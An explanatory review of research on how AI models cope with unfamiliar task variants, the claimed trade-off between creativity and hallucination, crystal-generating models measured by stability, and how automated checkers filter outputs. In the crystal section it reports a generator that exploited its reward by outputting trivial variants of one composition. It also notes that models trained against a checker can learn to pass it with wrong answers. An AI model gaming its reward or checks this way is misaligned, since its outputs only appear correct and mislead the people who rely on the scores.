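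The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect by itself, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Rare versions of a task also sometimes required more reasoning without causing more errors. When o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first, its accuracy was 99.9% instead of 100%, but it generated far more tokens while reasoning. The extra reasoning apparently prevented some of the errors that rare versions would otherwise have caused.

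### Are the altered tasks simply harder?

A model may do worse on an altered task because the task is unfamiliar or because it is more difficult. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't always make the original and altered versions equally hard. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 needs an extra symbol. To name a note of a melody in an unusual key, a model may first recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step.

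One way to control for difficulty is to compare altered versions with each other. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are more common in text. Difficulty does not explain this well, because base 16 needs six extra symbols and base 11 needs only one. The ciphers are stronger evidence, because it is hard to think of a measure of difficulty on which a shift of 2 is much harder than shifts of both 1 and 3.

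Difficulty was also central to a dispute about analogies. Three psychologists reported in 2023 that GPT-3 could solve many analogy problems about as well as people, including puzzles made of letters. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and separately Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, responded with puzzles in a shuffled alphabet. For example, if the alphabet begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n, j, and "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", then "f z t n" should change to "f z t j", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Models did worse on these puzzles than on puzzles in the normal alphabet, and the critics concluded that the earlier success had depended on similarity to the training data.

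The psychologists, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled puzzles also require precise counting, which language models were bad at. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used code to look up the positions of letters without being told to, and was about as accurate as the nearly 200 human participants. Without code, it did significantly worse than people.

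This shows that GPT-4 could solve unfamiliar analogies under some conditions. But Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first. Some of the improvement may have come from that reasoning.

Their reply also shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. A model can find the letter after "k" in the normal alphabet from memory, without counting. Shuffling the alphabet makes the puzzle harder by making that memory useless. Researchers can still rule out difficulties that have nothing to do with familiarity, such as longer numbers. *Absurd World* (2026) attempts this by splitting everyday problems into symbols, actions and rules, then changing the rules while keeping the complexity constant.

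### Altered research problems in 2026

Current models can handle far more demanding alterations than a sum in base 9. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 physics problems from experts who had solved them but not published the answers. Many of the experts had adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the old answer no longer applied. For example, one problem moves a published black hole calculation from five-dimensional spacetime to four-dimensional spacetime. An author of the original paper took about a day to redo the calculation.

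With web search and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 questions correctly. The researchers had first marked several of its answers wrong, then found errors in the experts' solutions. Without web search, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered 46 correctly.

On the black-hole problem, two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting them, which is the kind of mistake counterfactual tasks are designed to reveal. Even Opus 5.5 once took its starting values from a related paper instead of the question, though only when it had web access. The familiar version of a task can therefore mislead a model that looks it up as well as one that has memorised it.

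The test has no unaltered problems, so it can't directly measure how much worse models do on altered ones. But Astra got 98% of the altered problems right with web search, so it could have scored at most two percentage points higher on easier, familiar versions. The researchers ran each model only once under each condition, though, and some experts had used AI tools to find their solutions, which might have exposed a few answers.

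Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, do compare the two kinds of problem. In 63 problems a model must derive a published result, and in 43 it must work out what follows when some condition of a published result changes. A problem counts as solved only if every part is right. Without tools, four of the five models scored as follows:

| Model | Published results | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
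| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 74% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65% | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 33% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52% | 19% |

The best model did no worse under changed conditions, and the gap was larger for weaker models. However, the two sets don't contain matching versions of the same problems. They cover different mixtures of fields, and the problems with changed conditions usually have five parts instead of four. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each part right, independently of the others, it will solve 66% of four-part problems and 59% of five-part ones. The number of parts could therefore account for a gap like DeepSeek's, but hardly for one of 33 points.

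With tools for calculation and search, the models made fewer calculation errors on the changed problems (67, down from 123) but slightly more conceptual errors (75, up from 70). Tools evidently help more with the arithmetic of a changed problem than with recognizing which old arguments still apply.

Image generators also have trouble with changed rules. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tested 33 simple rules and altered versions of them, such as gravity that pulls to the left. Most models scored low on the altered rules, although the drop from their scores on the ordinary rules varied greatly between models.

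### Simple tasks, repeated

A model that can adapt a research calculation may still fail at something a child could do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, written in families of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

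This drop doesn't show that models find the variants harder than the originals. If each answer has an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of four correct answers in a row is only about 89%. Any model that makes occasional random errors will lose points under such a rule, even if all the questions are equally familiar. The result does show that the errors were mostly lapses rather than missing abilities, because each of the top five models could solve at least one question in every family when given several attempts.

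Models also fail these questions more often than they fail simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A model that miscounts mugs in a picture is more likely to have misperceived the picture than to have failed to cope with a new rule.

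Together with the physics results, these scores suggest that unfamiliarity no longer predicts well where the strongest models will make mistakes. These models got nearly all of a set of new research calculations right but still made scattered errors on elementary questions.

### Rare tasks and model size

Part of the improvement may come from larger models learning tasks that smaller ones never pick up. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. One task was to compare two items in a hidden order, and the other was to add two numbers, with the sum wrapping around like hours on a clock. Both tasks used arbitrary tokens as symbols, so the ordinary text was unlikely to contain examples of them. Some models got about 1,000 of these problems in every training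 batch, and others got one every ten batches.

Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. They also did better on problems held out of training, so they had learned something general and not just memorised examples. The problems were the same at every frequency, so when a task was harder for a given model to learn, the cause was its rarity and not the difficulty of the problems.

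Huang and colleagues explain the result with a simplified mathematical model, in which a network has room for a limited number of features. It keeps those with the highest utility, defined as

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task

Suppose one task makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, and each has three features with importances of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. If a feature's utility is its importance times its task's share of the data, the common task's features have utilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.18, while the best feature of the rare task has only 0.1. A network with room for three features will learn only those of the common task, however much data it is trained on. It needs room for a fourth before it starts to learn the rare task.

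Small models also forget between examples. When a rare problem appears, training adjusts the model slightly towards solving it, but updates for common text then undo the change before the next example arrives. In one test, the researchers varied the spacing of the problems but not their total number. Models given 100 problems together in one of every 100 batches learned the task less well than models given one problem in every batch. The larger models retained more between examples because their updates for common text interfered less with what they had learned about the rare task.

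This fits the pattern in the cipher experiment, where GPT-3.5 could sometimes decode a shift of 13 but no other, while GPT-4 could decode three shifts. It can't fully explain the 2026 results, since the largest model in the experiment was small by current standards and the leading models have also had extensive training in reasoning. It also doesn't cover a rule that a user invents on the spot. Such a rule never appears in the training data, so a model of any size can follow it only by applying something more general that it has learned.

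## Do more creative outputs contain more errors?

In tests of unfamiliar tasks, the request is novel. People also want novel answers, for instance when they ask for a story or a research idea. According to one popular view, creativity and hallucination come from the same mechanism, so a model can't have more of one without more of the other.

The main argument for expecting more errors in more creative outputs is that a model has to choose less likely words to produce something unexpected, and the likeliest words are often the true ones. *Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) calls hallucination a natural consequence of this flexibility. It also argues that an output that looks wrong may contain a good idea, since people once treated Copernicus's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun as heresy. That example shows that people can mistake a truth for an error, but not that making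 errors helps anyone find truths.

Scientists sometimes reach useful hypotheses by connecting ideas that seem unrelated. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, 2025) point out that a similar connection made by a model might look like a hallucination, and they expected methods that reduce hallucination to also reduce creativity. Tang, Li and colleagues (*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, 2026) cite an earlier finding that made-up outputs were more coherent and more like stories than true ones.

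The theorems on innovation imply a trade-off between novelty and accuracy for arbitrary facts, because nearly all new statements about such facts are false. It's less clear that this trade-off exists for the outputs people call creative. Researchers usually require a creative output to be appropriate as well as new, but they disagree about what makes it appropriate, and few of their experiments measure factual error.

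### Memorised text and quality

One early experiment seemed to support the trade-off. *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (de Wynter, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and found that outputs with more memorised text tended to be better.

They used 15 prompts of each of five kinds: topics for blog posts, openings of scientific papers, factual questions, passages from famous speeches and articles, and well-known openings such as "It was the best of times". For each prompt, they generated five texts and kept the longest. They couldn't search the models' training data, so they ran the texts through five online plagiarism checkers instead. People then marked factual errors, logical errors and faults of discourse, such as bad grammar or wandering off the topic. (The paper uses "hallucination" only for repeated text, so its factual errors are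 a separate category.)

Of the texts, 80% were flagged by at least one checker and 46% contained factual errors. Factual errors tended to fall as the amount of memorised text rose, with an average correlation of −0.45. The correlation ranged from −0.98 for GPT-4 to +0.58 for Galactica, a model for scientific writing. The evidence on discourse faults is weaker. The paper reports an average correlation of −0.39 between these faults and memorised text, but the nine values it lists average about +0.02.

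Differences between the kinds of prompt may explain much of the link with factual errors. The checkers flagged 96% of the texts that began with famous openings, partly because the opening was still in the text, and only 22% of these texts contained factual errors. Of the remaining texts, the checkers flagged 77%, and 51% contained factual errors. A continuation of a Dickens novel contains few claims that could be false, whereas a blog post about walnut allergy contains many. Each model's correlation also seems to be calculated from only five points, one for each kind of prompt, which would explain why the results vary so much.

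De Wynter and colleagues also told three models to avoid plagiarism when continuing the speeches and articles. The share of GPT-4's texts that at least one checker flagged fell from 100% to 60%. If memorisation was keeping the text accurate, factual errors should have risen, but the table of results covers only copying and originality, so it doesn't test that prediction.

### Scoring imagination and hallucination together

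Tang and colleagues built a better test, called Whiteboard, which scores both creativity and hallucination in the same output. They gave 79 models from 18 companies the same 80 prompts and collected 6,229 usable answers. The tasks included finding unusual uses for an object, writing a story from a sheet of facts, working out the consequences of one impossible premise, and solving programming problems without the standard techniques.

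In one story task, the fact sheet describes a character called Priya, who remembers left and right by touch, and a marble floor with raised cracks. One model had Priya use the cracks as a map to find the exit. The idea is new but uses only what is on the sheet, so it scored high for imagination and was not marked as a hallucination. In another task, a character called Otto can identify coins by their weight. A model wrote that he could tell from the weight which market stall the coins came from. Nothing on the sheet supports this, so it counted as a hallucination.

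"Hallucination" in Whiteboard therefore mostly means unfaithfulness to the prompt, not factual error. It also covers some failures to follow instructions. For example, one program was marked for hallucination because the model wrote reasoning before it, although the prompt allowed only a single block of data in a fixed format.

A program calculated the scores by fixed rules, without a language model as judge. It scored seven types of imagination and nine types of hallucination, which makes 63 pairs. Tang and colleagues calculated the correlation for each pair across the 79 models, using three versions of the scores, for a total of 189 correlations. They kept a correlation only if it remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and after controls for general capability and for any measurements that the two scores shared. Of the 23 that survived, 22 were negative.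 These are the strongest negative results for five types of imagination, and the one positive result:

| Type of imagination | Type of hallucination | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing analogies | Treating a feature of one thing as a fact about the other | −0.81 |
| Forming hypotheses | Missing or mismatched citations | −0.69 |
| Writing stories | Unsupported details | −0.66 |
| Extending an impossible premise | Contradictions and impossible physics | −0.61 |
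| Creative programming | Conflicts with the facts of the task | −0.60 |
| Drawing analogies | Unsupported details | +0.27 |

Tang and colleagues also examined each prompt separately. On all 55 prompts with enough variation to analyse, models with higher imagination scores tended to have lower hallucination scores, with a median correlation of −0.63. They conclude that imagination is the "antidote" to hallucination.

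### Is the negative result built into the scores?

The 22 negative correlations come from only nine distinct pairs, most of which appear in two or three versions of the scores, so they are not 22 independent results. The positive correlation comes from a tenth pair, and the other 53 pairs had no surviving correlation in any version.

A more serious problem is that Whiteboard rewards only supported novelty. In one version, the imagination score is

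imagination = raw score × g

where g is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the output stays within the limits of the prompt. Suppose two stories are equally inventive, with raw scores of 0.8, but g is 0.9 for one and 0.4 for the other. Their imagination scores are then 0.72 and 0.32. The second story loses imagination points for the same fault that raises its hallucination score, so a negative correlation can appear even if inventiveness and hallucination are unrelated.

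Another version subtracts a multiple of the hallucination score from the imagination score, and vice versa. If the multiple is positive, this can create a mechanical link between the two, although Tang and colleagues describe it as removing one. For example, if two unrelated scores have the same spread, subtracting a fifth of each from the other produces scores with a correlation of −0.38. Four of the five negative correlations in the table come from this version, all except the one for stories.

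Six of the 22 negative correlations come from the version with neither adjustment. Even in that version, the imagination scores seem to include evidence that the prompt supports the output. Tang and colleagues checked that the strongest pairs share no individual measurement, but two different measurements of the same thing will still be correlated, and they describe each of these pairs as "a single operation read from two sides". It's reasonable to define imagination as supported novelty, but the result is then largely that models whose outputs stick to the prompt by one measure also stick to it by another.

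As a partial check, two people independently rated 6,640 outputs from 0 to 4 for imagination and for unsupported content. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the program's, with correlations of 0.72 for imagination and 0.69 for unsupported content. However, the correlation between imagination and unsupported content across models was only −0.14 in the human ratings, compared with about −0.41 in the program's scores. The 95% confidence interval for the human figure runs from −0.37 to +0.11, so it is compatible with no relation. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the human ratings don't confirm the strength of the link.

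General ability may explain much of the rest. When Tang and colleagues controlled for it, the overall correlation shrank from about −0.41 to −0.093. They object that their measure of ability partly measures imagination, because it uses the average of a model's other imagination scores when the model has no public leaderboard score. They add that all 22 negative correlations individually passed the same control, but a correlation had to pass it to be counted among the 22.

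Whiteboard also distinguishes poorly between models. Differences between prompts account for 74.5% of the variation in imagination scores, and differences between models for only 0.41%. The test could separate 54 of the 1,653 pairs of models.

Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off. If more imagination required more hallucination, the human ratings of the two should have a clear positive correlation, unless the raters also marked down imaginative ideas that lacked support. No type of hallucination stood out in the ratings as especially useful, either. The raters considered about a fifth of the unsupported content acceptable, and this share varied only from 19% to 23% between types.

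### Better models and bolder outputs

Whiteboard has one answer from each model to each prompt, so it compares models with each other. Each model could still make more errors when it produces more good ideas. Suppose model A produces 20 good ideas and 5 errors at a cautious setting, and 30 good ideas and 15 errors at a bold one. Model B produces 40 good ideas and 2 errors at the cautious setting, and 50 good ideas and 12 errors at the bold one. Both models make more errors at the bold setting, but B has more good ideas and fewer errors than A when both use the same setting.

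Padmakumar and colleagues found a similar pattern, though they measured quality instead of errors. Their main score is the harmonic mean of n-gram novelty o, which they call originality, and quality q, a language model's rating of the output on a scale from 0 to 1:

novelty = 2oq/(o + q)

Short stories by OLMo-7B-Instruct, a model trained further after pretraining, had an average quality of 0.852, and 42.2% of their five-word runs were new. The harmonic mean of these averages is 2 × 0.422 × 0.852/1.274 = 0.564. The paper's figure is 0.547 because it calculates the score for each story before averaging. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so if only 5% of the runs had been new, the score would have been 0.094 despite the high quality. Original nonsense would also score badly because its quality would be low.

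Asking for more originality usually lowered quality. Explicitly requesting rare and original text reduced the quality of stories from 0.852 to 0.780 and raised the share of new six-word runs only from 68.0% to 69.4%. Prompting the model in rounds, and forbidding it each time to reuse themes and plot elements from its earlier attempts, raised the share to 73.0% but lowered quality to 0.738. On practical problems with household objects, the explicit request lowered both quality and originality.

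Changing the model worked better. Increasing OLMo's size from one billion to seven billion parameters raised the quality of its solutions to the household problems from 0.278 to 0.458, while the share of new five-word sequences stayed about the same (50.5% and 52.0%). The extra training that made OLMo-7B's wording more novel also improved the quality of its outputs in all three tasks. The final version of the paper, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, covers more models and attributes the gains from size and extra training to higher quality. A better base model of the same size, OLMo-2 7B, scored higher because its text was more original.

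The quality rating for stories and poems covers coherence, grammar and how well the model followed the prompt, but not accuracy. The household problems come closest to testing accuracy, because a solution loses points if it requires unavailable tools or is physically impossible.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* found a link within models between unseen wording and expressions that don't fit their context. In passages of fiction, the odds that an expression fitted fell by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2 with each increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty. The trends for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 were in the same direction but could easily be due to chance, since each model wrote only five passages. The ill-fitting expressions, such as GPT-5's description of a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs", were not factual errors.

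Whether more novel text contains more faults depends on what novelty means. Unseen wording was associated with faults in the models' text, but novelty recognised by expert writers was not associated with faults across all the passages, which included human writing. Of the annotations that called an expression novel, 5% also marked it as not making sense in context, compared with about 8% of all annotations.

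### What temperature does

Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness a program uses when it picks the next token. If the model gives token i a probability of p_i, then at temperature T the program uses

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest token even more, and higher ones make the probabilities more equal. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model considers three tokens:

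| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90.7% | 70% | 52.3% |
| Sydney | 7.4% | 20% | 27.9% |
| Melbourne | 1.9% | 10% | 19.8% |

At T = 2, for example, the program takes the square roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which are 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316, and divides each by their sum, 1.6. The chance of a wrong answer rises from 9.3% at T = 0.5 to 47.7% at T = 2.

This happens because the model's most likely answer is right and the alternatives are wrong. If the model had given Sydney 70% and Canberra 20%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would have increased the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 27.9%. If the user had asked for any Australian city, all three answers would have been correct, and a higher temperature would have added variety without adding errors. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how many of the less likely tokens lead to true answers.

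He and colleagues tested four Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters at different temperatures, using general-knowledge questions that had at least three accepted answers. Each model answered every question 50 times. They defined hallucination as the share of answers that were wrong, and creativity as the number of different meanings among the correct answers. When they raised the temperature of the eight-billion-parameter model from 0.6 to 1.0, both measures rose.

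They conclude that creativity comes with hallucination, but each score describes a set of 50 answers, not a single answer. Suppose a model gives 45 correct answers of two kinds and 5 wrong ones at the lower temperature, and 38 correct answers of four kinds and 12 wrong ones at the higher temperature. Both scores have risen, yet no individual answer is both creative and wrong, and none could be, because this definition of creativity counts only correct answers.

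The correct answers need not be new either. In the paper's example, which asks what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, the correct answers fall into three groups: nothing happens, the seeds pass through the digestive system, and "you eat watermelon seeds". The third repeats the question, and the other two are common knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that sampling more randomly produces both more variety and more errors on factual questions, but it doesn't test whether new claims are more often false.

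He et al. report that the largest model had the highest levels of both creativity and error. However, it belongs to an older generation of Llama than the eight-billion-parameter model, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

Raising the temperature may not add much novelty. In earlier work cited by He and colleagues, it made outputs only slightly more novel. Padmakumar and colleagues varied the temperature of OLMo-7B from 0.5 to 2.0 and found that originality kept rising, while their combined score for originality and quality rose at first and then fell as the text got worse. The best temperature differed between stories, poems and household problems.

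The negative correlation in Whiteboard doesn't depend on random sampling. Tang and colleagues repeated the test with 43 of the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, and the correlation between imagination and hallucination went from −0.33 to −0.72. The problems with the scoring rules apply here too, so the stronger correlation isn't better evidence that imagination prevents hallucination.

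### Do methods that reduce errors reduce creativity?

If one mechanism produces both creativity and hallucination, methods that suppress hallucination should make models less creative. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with three methods:

- **Chain of Verification:** the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check it, answers them, and revises the draft.
- **DoLa:** a language model processes text in a series of layers, and a program can read off a prediction for the next token from an early layer as well as from the last. DoLa subtracts the early layer's scores from the last layer's, which favours tokens that gained support along the way.
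- **Retrieval-augmented generation:** the approach behind QuCo-RAG, here adding the three best-matching passages from a collection of programming material.

They applied these to Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on two sets of tasks. The first has 199 programming problems, each with about 30 human solutions and a growing list of forbidden techniques. "Divergent" creativity is the share of techniques in the model's program that no human solution uses, so a program with five techniques, one of them new, scores 20%. The second set asks for stories that meet up to 39 constraints, and the measure is the variety of two-, three- and four-word sequences in the text.

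The changes in divergent creativity, relative to the same model without the method, were approximately:

| Method | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to 12.5% higher for the smallest model, 2% to 4% higher for two others, mixed for Mistral | 2% to 8% higher |
| DoLa | Mostly 0.5% to 2.5% lower | 2% to 8% lower |
| Retrieval | Between 5% lower and 3% higher | Not tested |

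Most of these effects are small. A 3% relative increase would raise a score of 20% to only 20.6%. But of the three methods for suppressing hallucination, only DoLa consistently lowered creativity, which suggests that suppressing hallucination doesn't necessarily lower it.

However, Banerjee and colleagues measured creativity, not factual error. They relied on earlier work for the claim that the methods reduce hallucination, which they define as factually incorrect content. Programs and invented stories contain few factual claims, so a method that raised creativity may not have reduced factual errors in the same outputs. The closest measure to an error rate is "convergent" creativity, which for programs is the share that work and avoid the forbidden techniques. It hardly changed with any of the methods.

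A program can get a high divergent score for unusual techniques even if it doesn't work, and a story can get one for varied wording even if it contains no new idea. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the questions in Chain of Verification lead the model to explore alternatives. But the method also gives the model extra rounds of writing, so a comparison with ordinary generation can't separate the effect of checking from the effect of revising. Retrieval may have had little effect because it found the wrong documents. The programming problems were written as brief stories, while the documents were mostly tutorials and technical manuals.

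To investigate why DoLa lowered creativity, Banerjee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it was about to write an unusually divergent program. Activity in the early layers predicted this best. This fits with a result from He and colleagues, who read answers from different layers. In the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, layer 8 of 32 gave the best balance of correct variety and accuracy. DoLa subtracts the predictions of an early layer, so it may remove some of the variety along with the errors.

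They then strengthened the five layers most closely associated with divergent programs and weakened the five least associated with them. In these experiments, at least, this raised divergent creativity in the Llama and Qwen models without reducing the share of programs that worked and obeyed the constraints. They found the same on stories, though they had the resources to test only one model.

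## What happens when every new output can be checked?

Experiments on creativity are hard to interpret partly because stories and household tips have no standard test of correctness. Crystal generators allow a cleaner comparison because a computer can check whether each repeating arrangement of atoms they produce matches a known crystal, and can estimate whether it is stable.

Instability in a crystal structure is only analogous to factual error. It is a defect in a proposed material, much as falsehood is a defect in a statement, but a crystal structure is not a claim about the world, so it can't be false.

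### Energy above hull

A crystal tends to break down if some mixture of other crystals, with the same overall proportions of elements, has less energy. Chemists therefore compare its formation energy (its energy per atom relative to the pure elements) with the lowest that any such mixture of known crystals can reach:

E_hull(f) = min Σ λ_j E_j, subject to Σ λ_j f_j = f

Here f is the composition of the new crystal, E_j and f_j are the formation energy and composition of known crystal j, and λ_j is the share of the atoms in crystal j. The shares can't be negative and must add up to one. The new crystal's formation energy minus E_hull is its energy above hull.

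Suppose elements A and B have formation energies of zero, and the only known compound, AB, has a formation energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A new crystal has three atoms of A for each atom of B. The competing mixture has half its atoms in AB and half in pure A, so its energy is −0.5 eV per atom. The new crystal is 0.05 eV per atom above the hull if its formation energy is −0.45, and 0.2 above if it is −0.3.

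This hull is an envelope of energies and is unrelated to the convex hull of the training data. A crystal's height above the energy hull therefore doesn't show whether a model interpolated or extrapolated.

*Crys-JEPA* (Liu, Kazeev and colleagues, 2026) counts a crystal as stable if its energy is less than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, a common threshold. The margin allows for materials such as diamond, which has slightly more energy than graphite but lasts. *LEMAT-GENBENCH* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025) counts a crystal as stable only if it is on or below the hull, and as metastable if it is up to 0.1 eV per atom above. The paper describes this range as a rule of thumb, because the atoms may not stay in their positions. Whether a crystal counts as stable also depends on the database, since a newly discovered competitor can lower the hull and make a "stable" crystal unstable.

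### Stability falls with distance

Liu and colleagues generated 10,000 crystals with each of ten models trained on the same database. They estimated the crystals' energies with a machine-learned force field, a neural network that approximates slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Models that produced more new crystals generally produced fewer stable ones. The correlation between the novelty and stability rates is about −0.92, or −0.72 without ADiT, the most extreme model.

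The results also give a rough estimate of how often new and known crystals were stable:

| Generator | New | Stable | New, stable and not a duplicate | Stable share of new crystals | Stable share of known crystals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDVAE | 96.5% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 28% | 83% |
| MatterGen | 86.6% | 47.0% | 34.6% | 40% | 93% |
| ADiT | 58.9% | 69.5% | 30.3% | 51% | 95% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others without accounting for duplicates, so the true gap between them is somewhat smaller. For MatterGen, about 60% of new crystals were unstable, compared with about 7% of known ones. If we treat instability as the equivalent of falsehood, this fits the common belief that new outputs are more likely to be false than known ones.

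However, the selection effect in the town of birthdays example also applies here. The training database consists mainly of stable crystals, so a model that copies a crystal from it will usually produce a stable one.

Another analysis by Liu and colleagues partly avoids this problem. They pooled the 100,000 crystals and ranked them by distance from the training crystals, using numerical fingerprints of their structure and composition. As they included more distant crystals, the share that was stable fell steadily, the share that was new rose, and the share that was both hardly changed. A smaller fraction of the new crystals must therefore have been stable. Distance seems to matter even among new crystals, as it did for Bonnasse-Gahot's image classifiers. The pool mixes ten models, though, so some of the trend may reflect differences between them.

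Kraß, Moosavi and Niepert (2026), in *GLASS*, tracked one crystal-generating model during training. Between 50,000 and one million training steps, the share of its crystals that passed structural checks rose from about 89% to 98.4%, almost exactly the rate for the training data. The share that passed and was also new fell from 45.45% to 3.16%. The model had become more reliable largely by reproducing known crystals. The checks cover properties such as the distance between atoms, so they are weaker than a test of stability.

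In *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*, Park and Walsh (2025) say that the trade-off between novelty and stability is a common expectation among chemists, not a law of nature. Both groups tried to weaken the trade-off by using a stability test in training.

### Training on what passes

Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary generator, then used it to produce candidates and discarded any that were invalid, duplicated or already known. To screen the rest for stability, they trained a second network, Crys-JEPA, to represent crystals with similar formation energies by similar lists of numbers. They ranked these candidates by their average distance, in this representation, from training crystals made of the same elements or a subset of them. They then trained the generator further on the closest candidates.

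The share of outputs that were valid, stable, unique and new rose from 23.3% to 44.9%, compared with 29.2% for MatterGen, the best of the ten earlier models. Quantum-mechanical calculations on 1,000 crystals from each gave 47.9% and 26.4%, so the gain wasn't an artefact of the force field.

The result depended on the choice of test. When Liu and colleagues instead ranked candidates by structural fingerprints, which carry no direct information about energy, the combined share fell slightly, to 21.9%. Retraining a model on its own new outputs therefore isn't enough unless the selection favours the right ones.

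Park and Walsh trained the crystal generator Chemeleon2 with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. Their score rewarded novelty, estimated stability and diversity. The share of crystals that were new, unique and within 0.1 eV of the hull rose from 15.9% to 61.3%. The share within 0.1 eV, new or not, rose from 51.2% to 72.1%, and novelty reached 97.5%.

Without the reward for diversity, the model learned to exploit the score. It generated nearly the same chemical composition every time, with small changes to the positions of the atoms, and these trivial variations counted as new and stable. Even with the diversity reward, the share of unique crystals fell from 99.4% to 88.7%. Liu and colleagues' retrained generator also produced duplicates. Of its outputs, 76.6% were stable, but only 45.2% were stable, unique and new, and only 16.7% were already known. At least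 14.7% must therefore have been duplicates of other new, stable outputs.

### The arithmetic of checking

A test can also be useful without any retraining, if people simply discard whatever fails it. Suppose a model produces 1,000 new candidates and 5% are right. A checker passes 95% of right candidates and 2% of wrong ones:

- Of the 50 right candidates, 47.5 pass on average.
- Of the 950 wrong candidates, 19 pass.
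- Of the 66.5 that pass, 47.5 are right, or about 71%.

In terms of odds,

odds after checking = odds before checking × (pass rate of right candidates / pass rate of wrong ones)

The odds that a candidate is right start at 50 to 950, or about 0.053. Passing the check multiplies these odds by 0.95/0.02 = 47.5, which raises them to 2.5, or five right candidates for every two wrong ones.

The pass rate of wrong candidates matters most, especially when right ones are rare:

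| Wrong candidates that pass | Share right after checking, if 5% were right before | Share right after checking, if 0.1% were right before |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 49% |
| One in a million | 99.998% | 99.9% |

With a near-perfect checker, almost every output that passes is correct, even if the model is wrong 999 times out of 1,000. If the checker also rejected half of the correct outputs, almost all of those that passed would still be correct, but the model would need about twice as many attempts to produce the same number of them.

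Checking can therefore make a model's new claims more accurate than its reproduced ones, contrary to the common belief. Suppose 5% of the reproduced claims are false and nobody checks them. The new claims are less accurate than these before checking, when 95% are false, and after the first checker, when 29% are false. After the near-perfect checker, they are far more accurate. The model is the same in all three cases, so anyone comparing error rates has to specify whether the rates cover everything the model generated or only what somebody kept.

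The tests for crystals are far from perfect. Betala and colleagues included a baseline of 2,500 structures made without a generative model. A program had filled known crystal patterns with random, electrically balanced combinations of elements and kept those that a fast force field placed within 0.1 eV of the hull. When Betala and colleagues used three other force fields and a reference set of about five million structures, only about 16% were within that range. Still, 14.1% of these randomly proposed and filtered structures were metastable, unique and new, almost as many as the 15.8% from MatterGen, a sophisticated generative model. When crystals had to be on or below the hull to count as stable, none of the 12 generators in the comparison produced more than 1% stable, unique and new crystals.

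The arithmetic also holds only if wrong candidates don't become more likely to pass. A model trained against a checker may learn to produce the wrong candidates that the checker misses, as Chemeleon2 did without the diversity reward.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes close to having a near-perfect checker. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a program verifies that every step follows from axioms or earlier results. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove, but they don't have to understand the proof.

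The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. An internal AI system found the proof, which comes with a Lean version.

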